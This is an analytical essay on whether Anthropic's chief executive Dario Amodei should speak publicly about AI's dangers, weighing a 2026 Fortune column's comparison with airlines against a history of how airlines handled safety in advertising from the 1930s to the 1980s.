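# Should Anthropic talk about AI's dangers? The airline comparison

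## What did Fortune argue, and what was it answering?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI and Google, it is a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021, partly over that company's approach to safety, and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Since then, Amodei has presented Anthropic as the developer most committed to building AI safely.

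He also talks about danger more bluntly than most people who run companies. In 2025, according to a Big Technology profile, he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In January 2026 he published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", about what might go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted its passages on biological attacks with "casualties potentially in the millions or more", autocratic governments armed with AI, and the AI companies themselves, a subject he admitted was awkward for someone in his job.

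Amodei has given the same reason for this over several years. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Anthropic probably appreciates the benefits of AI more than anyone, and that because so much good is at stake, "I feel obligated to warn about the risks" (transcript at The Singju Post). Fortune (2025) covered the same interview but described an industry split between doomers and optimists, with Anthropic's camp on one side and the chipmaker Nvidia's on the other.

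### The exchange with Gavin Baker

In August 2026, Gavin Baker, managing partner and chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the technology podcast *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said something to the effect that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Baker took the remark as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who gets to use very powerful AI. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, called it "hubristic". He also repeated his earlier accusation that Amodei is after regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies they were meant to restrain. On this theory, Anthropic frightens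 the government into writing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and those rules then put its smaller rivals out of business.

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called the quotation "completely false". Sasha de Marigny, the company's chief brand and communications officer, wrote that it was "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it.

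In his reply, Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, then said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because "it is consistent with Dario's public messaging". This was an odd use of a rumour, since he now treated its plausibility as evidence, whether or not the remark was genuine. That is fair enough as a claim about reputation, but the people he described were technology insiders, while the complaint that followed concerned the general public.

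That complaint, pieced together from Kahn's account and Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, is that Amodei's warnings had done harm without achieving their purpose. They were supposed to bring about stricter regulation, and in Baker's view they had failed. Meanwhile they fed a hostility to AI that was turning into local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. That hostility makes business harder for every AI company, and Baker feared it would make the United States lose its lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) quotes Baker writing on X that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and, as the head of a company about to become one of the most important in the world, should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Baker wanted him to lead with AI's benefits, above all in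 medicine, while staying open to rules if they proved necessary.

### Amodei's two-part answer

Amodei rarely posts on social media. On Saturday 15 August he answered Baker at length on X, first about regulation and then about messaging.

The regulation half matters here because of Sacks's theory that Anthropic issues warnings in order to capture its regulators. Anyone who believes this will hear each new warning as lobbying, whatever its content. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. His main example was SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, which exempts any company below a $500 million threshold. He also denied having lost. The Trump administration was reportedly moving towards testing frontier models before their release, which he was "very supportive" of, whereas six months earlier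 most of the industry had been pushing to override state rules with no federal rules in sight. His success may have been more partial than he made it sound. He wanted the tests to cover open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) once they came near the frontier, but Benzinga notes a report from earlier that month that the White House had told the companies it would exempt open-weight models.

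On messaging, Amodei first denied the charge. He wrote that his public statements had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He had published one major essay on each, and he wrote the optimistic one, "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), because he thought the industry was not painting an inspiring enough picture. He blamed any reputation he has as a prophet of doom on social media clips, which he said make his statements sound gloomier to attract clicks.

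Amodei's complaint has some merit. In Big Technology's version, his jobs prediction concerned *entry-level* white-collar work. Fortune's 2025 article has him predicting the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, and Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, also leaves out the qualification while reporting his complaint about being made to sound gloomy. Even the January essay was not all alarm, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Still, Baker was worried about what people had heard, which may differ from the balance of what Amodei had written. If an executive writes as many hopeful essays as grim ones but only the grim ones are widely reported, that balance is not much of a defence, because he can foresee which ones will get the coverage.

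The central passage of the post, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), is about trust. Amodei conceded that AI is unpopular and called this a big problem, but he did not think executives who warn about its risks, himself included, were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", in which ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect all of them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said the causes go back decades and that AI is only the latest case.

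He therefore thought that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", which some people had urged Anthropic to run, would fail, because an audience that already expects to be tricked will take cheerful promises as one more trick. He wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché, that most people think it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He told his critics that a better criticism than theirs was that AI companies, including Anthropic, have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He said Anthropic was doing more in biology and medicine, and he hoped for early signs of results in the coming months.

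An OpenAI employee raised a good objection to this remedy, summarised in The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. She observed that the pharmaceutical industry produces medical advances all the time and remains one of the least trusted industries. She wrote that people will also judge AI companies by their prices, lobbying and secrecy, and by who ends up with the gains and the power. Her objection weakens Amodei's remedy more than his explanation of the distrust. If drug companies can save lives and stay unpopular, then distrust of companies does run deep, as he says, but a cure for cancer might not reduce it. The comparison doesn't support Baker either, since nobody attributes the drug industry's unpopularity to executives talking too much about side effects.

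Amodei wrote that until the results arrive, he would avoid empty promises and address the risks honestly. This was already Anthropic's stated position. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) had named "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of the principle on which the company was built. In August he argued that honesty is right in itself, and that for public trust it is "no worse than" keeping quiet about the risks or changing the subject, and possibly better, because people know by instinct that the risks are real.

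The second ground is Amodei's claim that silence would do no better than warnings at making people like AI companies. He did not promise that warnings would make anyone like them. The claim holds only if the public already senses the danger before any executive mentions it.

Baker and Amodei disagree less about the cause of the backlash than the tone suggests. PYMNTS reports Baker as saying that the warnings had *helped* drive it, while Amodei said that they were not *primarily* responsible. Both statements could be true if warnings from AI leaders account for, say, a tenth of the public's hostility. The two men disagree more sharply about what to do next. Baker thought a more positive message from Amodei would help, but Amodei thought people would not believe one.

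### The airline argument

Ten days later, on 25 August, Fortune published a commentary by its news editor Catherina Gioino. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, does not mention Baker, but she comes down on his side of the question about messaging, and she adds what he had lacked, a precedent. Airlines too sell something that can kill their customers, and in her account they found out the hard way not to talk about it. She writes as a columnist and does not lay the argument out in steps. Laid out, it goes roughly like this:

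1. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing. They left it to the compulsory briefing on board, and even that they now present as entertainment.
2. They did so because the word calls up the danger. A company that states a fear about itself therefore does itself more harm than one that says nothing.
3. Amodei's warnings, and his habit of tying Anthropic's name to safety, work the same way on a general audience. People come away with the idea that all AI companies, Anthropic among them, are bringing on a dystopia.
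4. The warnings do impress engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who see them as diligence. But these people would have trusted Anthropic's motives in any case.
5. So Anthropic's talk of danger loses it more than it gains, and the AI industry should learn what the airlines learned.

Gioino supports the first premise with a historian's research into 1930s airline advertising, a 1980s Pan Am campaign, and an aviation security expert's view of what the industry did after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. She supports the second with the linguist George Lakoff's point that people told not to think of an elephant will think of one. The third rests on an Anthropic television advertisement that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first took for satire, and on a few polls that show public opinion of AI getting worse. She hedges the last steps of the argument, writing that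 Amodei's approach "may be" pushing users against AI, that the specialists were "arguably" already on his side, and that the industry "may need" to relearn the lesson.

Gioino gives the fourth premise only one short paragraph, but her argument depends on it. Without it, she would have shown only that warnings hurt Anthropic with one audience and help it with another, and the company might reasonably accept that trade, especially since the second audience includes its customers. She needs the benefit to be close to zero. Yet near the top of the same article, she credits Anthropic's safety-first positioning with assuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. If the positioning gave them that assurance, they did not have it beforehand. She may mean that buyers always trusted Anthropic's motives and only needed reassurance about its products, but a customer choosing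 between suppliers is unlikely to make that distinction.

Gioino also assumes, without saying so, that a company should judge its statements about danger by their effect on its image and sales. That obviously applies to an airline's advertising department, but whether it applies to Amodei depends on the purpose of his statements.

### Reassurance, admission and warning

A company can bring up the dangers of its product in at least three ways, and Gioino's argument runs them together.

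A *reassurance* is a company's statement that its product is safe. An *admission* is a company's statement that customers fear its product or that the product has a fault. A *warning* is a company's statement that its product or its whole industry could do serious harm, intended to get people or governments to act.

Reassurances, admissions and warnings all mention the danger, but they differ in what the speaker wants from the listener. Someone who reassures wants the listener to stop worrying and buy, so a reassurance that leaves people more worried has failed. Someone who admits a danger usually has the same commercial aim but pursues it through candour. Someone who warns wants listeners to worry somewhat, because people who are not worried will not act. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for people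 who lose their jobs to AI, and said that Anthropic would put substantial money behind them. Readers who finished the essay uneasy and wrote to their senator would have done what he hoped, whatever they now felt about Claude.

Here is how the items in Gioino's article sort themselves under these definitions.

| Item in the article | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Airline advertisements of the 1930s, without mountains, night flying, open water or maintenance work | None: the airlines kept silent |
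| Pan Am's campaign of the 1980s about its own safety and security | Reassurance |
| The industry's decision, after Lockerbie, to stop using the word "safe" | An end to reassurance |
| Safety briefings on board, in the form of short films and songs | Instructions that the law requires |
| Anthropic's claim to be the company most committed to safe AI | Reassurance |
| Anthropic's television advertisement, which asks whether AI can be trusted | Admission, with some warning in it |
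| Amodei's statements about AI risk and job losses | Warning |

None of the airline examples is a warning, and none is clearly an admission. Pan Am told passengers that it was safe, and then a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft. Companies may well learn from this not to promise safety, but they can learn little from it about announcing a danger in advance, which is close to the opposite act. A company that warned of a disaster looks prescient when it happens, or perhaps complicit, but it doesn't look as if it gave false assurances. The airline counterpart to Amodei's essays would be a chief executive telling Congress that airliners, including his own, might kill people in great numbers unless the government tested them first, and Gioino offers no example of that.

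Her wording obscures the difference between reassuring the public and warning it. She writes that Amodei "is trying to reassure the public about AI" but keeps bringing up safety, which makes him sound like Pan Am, trying to reassure people but choosing his words badly. A few paragraphs later she describes his "public warnings about AI risk and job losses". She then uses evidence about reassurance to draw a lesson about warnings.

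She can defend the step in two ways, and both have some force. The first is that Anthropic does reassure people. When it says that AI is dangerous and that it is the company taking the most care, the second claim is a sales pitch that works by making the rest of the industry look worse. An airline that advertised itself as the safe one would be doing much the same, and the passengers it frightened might well take the train instead. The comparison fits this part of Anthropic's conduct closely.

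The other defence is that the speaker's purpose makes no difference. If the mere word brings the crash to mind, it will do so whether an airline says "we are safe", "you may be nervous" or "regulators must act". The argument would then rest entirely on the psychology in the second premise, and the airlines would only illustrate it. But such a general mechanism would also count against much positive advocacy. At the end of August Baker published his own six-part case for data centres on X. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped to spread it, as Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports. One part says that newer facilities can sharply cut their water use. That reassurance names the very thing that a data centre's neighbours fear, so if naming a fear is always worse than silence, Baker should not have mentioned it.

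### Which cause did Amodei name?

According to Gioino's one-sentence summary, Amodei wrote in his post of 15 August that the public viewed AI negatively because the industry had so far produced too few of the good things it promised, not because of comments about risk by him or any other AI chief executive.

Both halves of that differ from what he wrote. He said that warnings were not *primarily* the cause, which leaves room for them to have done some of the damage, whereas Gioino has him flatly denying that they were the cause. He named the cause as a decades-old distrust of companies and governments in general. He raised the undelivered benefits later in the post, as the fairest criticism of AI companies and as what would have to change before people trusted them again. Fortune's readers could have known this, since Ma had put the crisis of trust in a headline on 16 August and Kahn had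 quoted the passage two days later.

The difference affects how well the airline argument answers him. If the public is merely disappointed and waiting for results, an AI company could stay quiet about the risks until the results come in, as Gioino recommends, and lose nothing. But if the public already suspects that companies hide things, a company that talked about catastrophe for years and then went silent in the months before selling shares to the public would confirm that suspicion. Ma notes that both Amodei and Altman had already softened their predictions about jobs as their companies moved toward going public. Amodei rejected a cheerful campaign because he thought people would see through it. The same objection applies to a tactical silence, and Gioino does not address it.

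Gioino and Amodei still contradict each other about how the public reacts. Gioino holds that stating a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing, while Amodei holds that honesty about the risks is no worse for trust than ignoring them. Amodei's claim depends on people already having the fear. Gioino's is strongest when they don't, as with the passenger who was thinking about the beach until the airline mentioned crashes.

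## How did airlines come to avoid talking about safety?

The first generation of airline passengers already thought about crashes without advertisements reminding them. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, the worst year of the early period, according to *Why safety isn’t safe*, a post on the airline advertising blog Fly the Branded Skies. Hardly anyone flew then, and the same death rate among today's passengers would mean about 7,000 deaths a year. John Frederick, a marketing professor at the University of Texas, wrote in 1942 that surveys had found fear was the main reason Americans didn't fly, with cost a distant second.

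So the airlines' *norm of silence*, their informal custom of not explicitly mentioning danger or safety in advertising, developed when people were already afraid of flying. This is a problem for Gioino's argument, which applies best to passengers who have forgotten the danger.

### Soothing pictures and safety boasts

Gioino cites research by the historian Richard Popp as evidence that the custom is old. According to Gioino's summary, airlines in the 1930s had an unwritten rule against pictures of mountains, night flying, open water and maintenance work, because any of these could make readers think of a crash before they reached the text. A mountain could suggest a collision, and a mechanic working on an engine could suggest that engines fail.

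Popp's *Commercial pacification*, which covers the 1920s to the 1970s, is about more than these taboos. It describes how the American advertising trade treated fear of flying as a marketing problem that well-designed campaigns could solve. Airlines kept adding seats, and to fill them they had to recruit people who had never flown, many of whom were frightened. Not mentioning crashes can keep regular customers comfortable, but it doesn't give someone who stays at home out of fear a reason to fly. The campaigns therefore tried to calm such people, "subtly – and sometimes, not so subtly", according to *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, a summary from his university, UWM.

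Two ideas guided the advertisers. One was that fear of flying was feminine, and the other was that it was a symptom of an underdeveloped psyche. Both put the problem in the customer rather than the aircraft, which was convenient for airlines at a time when aircraft crashed fairly often. Advertisers could address the fear without mentioning crashes by showing flying as what confident, grown-up people do and letting readers draw their own conclusions about anyone who took the train.

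Many airlines also said outright that they were safe. *Marketing communications in a time of change* (Gladden, 2022) reviewed more than 2,000 interwar transport posters, together with brochures, magazine advertisements and films from Britain and North America. It found that companies in established forms of transport conveyed safety by association, while car makers and airlines, whose technologies were new, were "far more explicit in their claims". *Fly the Branded Skies* likewise found that American airlines openly advertised their safety records in the 1930s and 1940s.

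This conflicts with Popp's taboos less than it seems to, because the taboos, as Gioino lists them, covered pictures that suggest danger but not the word "safe". An advertiser could print a sunlit aeroplane above a line about the company's safety record. If airlines learned to avoid the word itself, as Gioino says they did "long ago", they learned it after the 1930s. Gladden's comparison suggests this is because a company has to tell people that an unfamiliar technology is safe but can just hint at the safety of a familiar one.

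### The Low Level dispute

Airlines in the 1930s did object when one carrier suggested that it was safer than another. American Airlines seemed to do this, probably in the winter of 1937–38. The date is inferred from Time's account of the quarrel, which mentions that a United Air Lines plane had crashed near Hayden's Peak, Utah, in October. That crash happened in 1937.

American had just hired a new advertising agency, Blackett-Sample-Hummert. American soon ran large advertisements in newspapers and magazines with a photograph of a cheerful girl in a bathing suit and the question "Is there a Low-Level Airway through Southern Sunshine to California?" The airway was American's main route, which ran south-west from Newark through Washington and Memphis to Fort Worth, then along the Mexican border to Los Angeles. The advertisement gave the average altitude on American's routes to Los Angeles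 as 1,101 feet.

Nothing in this mentioned safety, but W. A. Patterson, the president of United, thought American was telling the public that its flights were safer as well as more comfortable. United flew to California by a more northerly route, and it had just lost an aircraft in the mountains. According to Time, this broke the airlines' custom of keeping up a united front against the fear of flying and against all ground transport. They kept to it because a customer who hears that one airline's route is needlessly risky "may take a train" instead of switching to another airline.

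After brooding for two weeks, Patterson bought a big advertisement in the *Chicago Tribune* for a statement "In behalf of air transportation". The heading was a reproachful question about what the "REAL FACTS" of coast-to-coast flying were. He pointed out that the Rocky Mountains run from Canada to Mexico, so every airline has to cross them to reach California. He also claimed that United flew over fewer miles of mountain than American and that the highest point on its route was lower. He then seems to have thought better of the comparison, and asked, "what of it?"

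Time found a problem with Patterson's claim about the highest point. Official airways extended 25 miles on either side of the centre line, and Hayden's Peak, at 12,473 feet, was about 24 miles south of the centre of United's, so it was within the airway. Patterson had used what he called a "normal airway width", which excluded the peak, although United's aircraft had crashed near it.

Charles Rheinstorm, a vice president of American, denied that American's route had the higher peak, and seems to have been just as hurt by Patterson's remarks about the weather. The two airlines' presidents then settled the matter over dinner. *Time* expected American to drop the Low Level Route and go back to advertising speed, comfort and hostesses.

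The custom was stricter in one way than the rule Gioino describes, since American offended without using the word "safe". It was also looser, since Patterson's complaint was about the comparison. Time gave a commercial reason for the custom, which was worry about *spillover*, the effect of one company's message on demand for its rivals' products.

### When does it pay to break the silence?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that an airline carries a share *s* of all passengers. It makes itself safer, advertises the fact, and gains *g* percentage points of market share. The advertisement also reminds everyone that aircraft crash, so the whole market shrinks by a fraction *c*. The airline ends up with more passengers than before only if

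(*s* + *g*)(1 − *c*) > *s*.

Suppose the advertising airline starts with 20% of the market and gains 2 points, while 5% of all passengers stop flying. Out of every 100 original passengers, it now carries 22 × 0.95 = 20.9, slightly more than before. Its rivals drop from 80 to 78 × 0.95 = 74.1, a loss of 5.9. Fewer than one of those passengers moved to the advertiser, and the other five stopped flying.

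| Per 100 original customers | Before | One airline advertises | All copy it, no further shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertiser | 20 | 20.9 | 19 |
| Its rivals | 80 | 74.1 | 76 |
| No longer flying | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The advertiser breaks even when *c* = *g*/(*s* + *g*), which here is 2/22, or about 9.1%. If *c* is lower, the advertiser profits from frightening people, even though the industry as a whole loses.

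Its rivals must then decide whether to respond. If they copy the campaign and win back the lost share without scaring off anyone else, they recover to 76 and the first airline falls to 19, below where it started. If their reply frightens away another 5% of those still flying, they end up with about 72.2 and would have done better to say nothing. United was roughly in this position. Patterson had to answer American's hint, but each line he published about mountains reminded readers of the danger. Both companies were better off privately agreeing to stop than winning the argument.

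The nearest evidence on the real-life size of *c* comes from crashes, which are presumably far more frightening than advertisements. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, by the economist Ian Savage, cites a study of Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, in which an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average. Demand for the other airlines temporarily fell by 5%. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) looked at the share prices of American airlines that had not crashed, and found signs that some passengers switched to these rivals but also that the crash hurt them.

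If a crash reduces competitors' business by about 5%, an advertisement about safety would probably reduce it much less. Suppose it puts off 1% of passengers. The airline in the illustration then needs to gain only about 0.2 points of market share to come out ahead. So the fear of losing customers to the train explains why airlines *collectively* wanted silence, but it doesn't explain very well why each of them kept to it. The possible gain must have been tiny, or the airlines must have expected rivals to retaliate, as United did.

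### Manners in the advertising trade

In the 1930s, most people in American advertising also disapproved of attacking competitors, whatever the product. Beard, in *Competition and Combative Advertising*, read some 140 trade-press articles on the subject and found that in the first half of the twentieth century most writers thought advertising should enlarge the whole market. One of them described in 1910 how two steamship lines had fought an advertising war until they realised that the number of passengers was not fixed, and that both would gain if more people learned to enjoy travelling by water. In 1935 an agency executive complained that too few of his colleagues saw the advantage of "plugging the whole field of which they are a unit".

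Beard calls this symbiotic competition, in which competitors benefit from one another's advertising, and says it is typical of new technologies whose markets can still grow. Air travel in 1938 was such a market. The dinner between the two presidents was therefore partly ordinary good manners, which steamship companies would have recognised.

Those manners later changed, but airlines still did not compare their crashes. Advertisers began to compare themselves openly with their competitors in the 1960s and 1970s, and Beard cites some estimates that 30 to 40% of all advertisements now do so. Airlines joined in on other subjects, such as punctuality. In 1988, according to Stanfel's *American Airlines Corporation*, American built a campaign called "The On-Time Machine" around its first place in a government ranking of punctuality.

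Industry norms in the 1930s also allowed airlines to praise their safety, so long as the claim covered all of them. In 1938, probably less than a year after the Low Level truce, 21 domestic airlines and Pan American joined other aviation companies in sponsoring a National Air Travel Week. In a newspaper feature about the event, *2,000,000 Now "Fly Through the Air With the Greatest of Ease"*, Watson told readers that they were safer in a modern airliner than driving their own cars between the same cities. He reported that the airlines had flown 945,476 miles per fatal accident in 1928 and 13,214,301 in 1937, about fourteen times as many.

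Watson was a journalist, though his feature was very friendly to the industry. He raised readers' fear directly in order to dismiss it. He told them to forget the idea that they were entrusting their lives to a reckless "knight of the air", because the modern pilot had a home and a flower garden, played good golf and saw a doctor every three months or so. Watson also wrote about night flying, bad weather and engine failure, much the same subjects that the airlines kept out of the pictures in their advertisements.

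By the 1960s a reputation for soundness had become a little dull. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that United hired the Leo Burnett agency in 1965 to give it a new image. The agency's staff quoted a male passenger who credited the airline with "great dependability, reliability and soundness" but complained that it had no sex appeal. They wanted more warmth and fun. An airline whose customers talk like that no longer needs to advertise its safety record. In 1967 the small carrier Pacific Air Lines ran an advertisement that openly mentioned fear, and it became notorious.

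### What the publicists said in 1989

The clearest explanation of why airlines kept quiet about safety comes from 1989, when The Holmes Report, a publication about public relations, asked several airlines' publicists how they dealt with the subject. They said they avoided it as far as they could. A bomb had destroyed the Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in December 1988. Within a few months, a 737 had crashed in England after its crew apparently shut down the wrong engine, an engine had fallen off a Piedmont airliner in Chicago, and nine passengers had died when a door came off a United 747 near Hawaii.

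Airlines avoided talking about safety for two main reasons. First, a passenger who keeps hearing how safe an airline is begins to wonder why it needs to convince him. Fly the Branded Skies describes the same reaction to the phrase "natural cheese", which brings unnatural cheese to mind. Second, even a careful airline can have a crash, and if it has spent millions on telling people how safe it is, it loses its credibility. Bill Jackman of the Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, said that in such a case "you look worse than if you had kept your mouth shut". The crisis consultant Steven Fink later compared safety advertising to Russian roulette.

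Only the first objection is about how listeners react to the word "safe." The second is about what happens when events contradict a promise, and it would hold even if nobody minded hearing about safety. Both are objections to reassuring people, so neither applies to a company that warns of a danger.

Publicists also had reasons specific to terrorism. Jim Lundy of Delta said that describing security measures in detail would help somebody get around them, and the publicist for the Israeli airline El Al thought that boasting about security was like issuing a challenge.

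Jackman called it "historically" unusual for airlines to talk about safety independently. This makes it hard to accept Gioino's account that the Lockerbie bombing finally convinced the whole industry to stop using the word. The bombing may have strengthened the custom, but publicists interviewed in the following months described a habit they already had.

The silence had not kept the public calm, either. The Holmes Report cites a poll from the same year in which 64% of Americans thought flying was less safe than five years earlier, and only 20% thought it was safer. Respondents blamed old aircraft and poor maintenance more often than terrorism. They had heard about all of these from the news. Their impression was probably too gloomy. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in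 1979–86, although accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the long-term trend. By saying little, the airlines left this impression largely uncorrected. The airlines may not have minded much, since The Holmes Report found no sign that people were flying less.

### Hints and borrowed statistics

Airline publicists avoided mentioning safety but conveyed it in other ways. Al Becker of American Airlines said of safety, "you do it; you don't talk about it", but he explained that the company advertised the skill and training of its people, especially its pilots and mechanics. Readers could infer from praise of the ground crew that the planes were safe. Some competitors thought even this went too far, and one said American was "riding for a fall".

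Pictures of maintenance work were forbidden in the 1930s, but by the late 1980s maintenance was American Airlines' favourite way to hint at safety. Perhaps the airline had understood that people want to hear about mechanics if they already blame crashes on bad maintenance, but not if they haven't thought about engines. Whatever the reason, the taboo did not reflect something permanent in how passengers think.

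Fly the Branded Skies lists other coded references to safety: a pilot in the picture, a ramp agent guiding an aircraft in, the words "reliability" and "experience", an airliner flying into the sunset. By that standard nearly all airline advertising is about safety, which may stretch the idea too far, since airlines have little to photograph besides aircraft and the people who work on them. But the post also describes two advertisements that its author considers entirely about safety. The earlier one, apparently from soon after a discount airline's crash in 1996, never mentions safety. The other is from shortly after 11 September 2001.

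El Al hinted at its safety through its procedures. It asked passengers to come two hours before an international flight instead of one, and its guards were easy to see. Its publicist said passengers put up with the delay because they could tell the security checks were more thorough. The inconvenience was more persuasive than a slogan, partly because the airline had to give something up to impose it.

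When safety figures were needed, the airlines preferred others to quote them. Delta and others left the general case for air safety to the Air Transport Association, which publicised the government's statistics because, as Jackman explained, a third party's endorsement is more credible. The favourite comparison was with cars. Savage observes that airlines and their trade associations have never hesitated to say that flying is safer than travelling by land, or that it grows safer every decade. Jackman was also happy to say that American carriers were safer than foreign ones, so the industry's united front seems to have included only American carriers.

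Airlines avoided talking about safety in advertising and publicity, but not necessarily with the people on board. John Lampl, who handled public affairs for British Airways in the United States, said the airline did not discuss its safety problems externally, but if something went wrong, it told its passengers what the problem was and what it was doing about it. He thought most of them appreciated the honesty.

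### Crandall's offer

In 1991 Robert Crandall, the chief executive of American Airlines, proposed ending the custom of not talking about safety. He told the Association of National Advertisers that airlines should drop the notion that they may compete on "the thickness of their ham sandwiches" and their wine lists but that it is "not nice" to talk about the quality of their maintenance. According to Fly the Branded Skies, which takes the speech from *Advertising Age*, he said that American had already drawn up storyboards for a commercial, which it would broadcast if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ever published safety statistics for individual airlines. The FAA produced no such ranking, and American never made the commercial.

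Crandall's condition was sensible, because an airline that claims to be safer than its competitors has to prove it. Punctuality is easy to prove because each airline has thousands of flights a month, and each flight either arrives within 15 minutes of its scheduled time or doesn't. But fatal accidents are so rare that most airlines have none in most years, so an airline's accident record depends largely on luck.

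Rose shows how badly this distorts a ranking. One more accident in five years can greatly raise a typical airline's accident rate. World Airlines had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, and because it flew so little, its rate was more than 51 per million departures. The next highest rate among the large airlines in the sample was 12.5. Rose also reports figures for 19 new jet airlines founded after the government stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978. As a group, they looked far more dangerous than the established carriers, with a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights. Yet 16 of the 19 had no passenger deaths on domestic flights, and the other three had one fatal accident each. A league table would have put most of these new companies level with the safest airlines in the country and a few at the bottom, and it would have been little help to a traveller choosing an airline.

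Safety could also be measured by the number of engines that crews shut down in flight or the amount an airline spends on training. Savage regards such measures as hard to obtain and interpret, since even specialists cannot say exactly how much a given amount of training improves safety. Statisticians also cannot tell mainstream American airlines apart by their safety records.

This puzzles economists, because standard theory predicts the opposite. If two airlines are equally safe, they can compete only on price, and each undercuts the other until neither makes a profit. Both would do better if one offered more safety at a higher fare and the other less safety at a lower one, since customers differ in what they will pay. Savage models this and finds that the two airlines should differ as much as they can. But the model assumes that passengers know which airline is safer. In practice, they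 can recognise a notoriously bad carrier but can't tell a very safe one from a merely safe one, so they won't pay extra for the added safety.

In the illustration's terms, *g* is close to zero. If an airline spends money on extra safety and advertises it, hardly any customers switch from its rivals, because nobody can check the claim. Even a very small *c* then makes the campaign a mistake. Savage gives both reasons and adds that people regard it as "somewhat unseemly" to boast of a better crash rate. His account suggests that airlines are silent less because they discovered how strongly words affect passengers than because they have no safety advantage they can demonstrate.

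Savage thinks safety does become part of the competition where differences are large enough for travellers to see. He cites a study covering 2000 to 2007 in which the risk of death was about 1 in 14 million flights in traditional rich countries, 1 in 2 million in newly industrialised ones and 1 in 800,000 in the remaining developing countries. On long routes served by airlines from more than one of these groups, passengers can choose between airlines with very different risks.

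Today airlines address safety most openly in the briefing before take-off. Gioino thinks they made it entertaining because people do not want to think about safety before a flight. She may be right, though an airline might equally make its briefing funny so that people will watch it. The law requires every airline to give a briefing, so, unlike an advertisement, it gives passengers no reason to wonder why this particular airline brought up safety.

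## What happened when airlines did talk about danger?

The most notorious airline advertisement to break the usual silence about danger filled a page of the *New York Times* on 28 April 1967. Pacific Air Lines had hired Stan Freberg, a comedian who also made advertisements, to bring some honesty to airline advertising. *Time* quotes his headline, "HEY THERE! YOU WITH THE SWEAT IN YOUR PALMS", and the statement below it that "most people are scared witless of flying". Freberg added that the pilot wondered "if this is it" every time a Pacific plane took off.

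Freberg admitted to customers that they were afraid of what the airline was selling. Matthew McCarthy, Pacific's chief executive and biggest shareholder, defended this admission to Time as "basically honest". According to Fly the Branded Skies, the vice president of marketing and the director of advertising lost their jobs within days.

Pacific merged with two other carriers to form Air West, under pressures that had little to do with advertising. The legend that the advertisement also drove the airline into bankruptcy two months later is false.

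The remaining evidence, the dismissals, is weaker than it looks. They came too soon for anyone to have learned much from ticket sales, and Fly the Branded Skies gives no sales figures. They do show that somebody with power at Pacific thought the campaign was a disaster, but not whether passengers agreed.

The joke about the pilot also makes this a poor test of whether admissions of fear put people off in general. A nervous passenger who reads that other people are nervous too learns nothing about the aircraft, and may even feel a little better. But reading that the pilot has doubts gives him a reason to worry, even if he knows it is a joke.

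### Pan Am advertises its security

Pan Am had a much better reason to talk about danger in 1986. After a series of terrorist attacks in Europe and the Middle East, many Americans stopped booking flights overseas. Fireman (1986), in *Pan Am spearheads fight against hijackers*, reports that the airline's transatlantic flights were about 45% full in April, down a third from the year before.

That month Pan Am announced it would ask the government for permission to add $5 to each one-way transatlantic fare to help pay for extra security. The Los Angeles Times' *$5 on Transatlantic Flights* quotes Martin Shugrue, the airline's vice-chairman, who expected customers to complain about the delays but put up with them. He didn't believe strong security programmes would scare people away. Others in the industry said privately that American carriers needed such fees because their foreign competitors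 would not have to follow the new American security rules.

Pan Am developed a security programme called Alert in May with the help of Israeli consultants, then promoted it in full-page newspaper advertisements. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which investigated the Lockerbie bombing, quoted one of them. In it, Pan Am called Alert "one of the most far-reaching security programs in our industry" and said its own experts would screen passengers, employees, baggage and aircraft "with unrelenting thoroughness".

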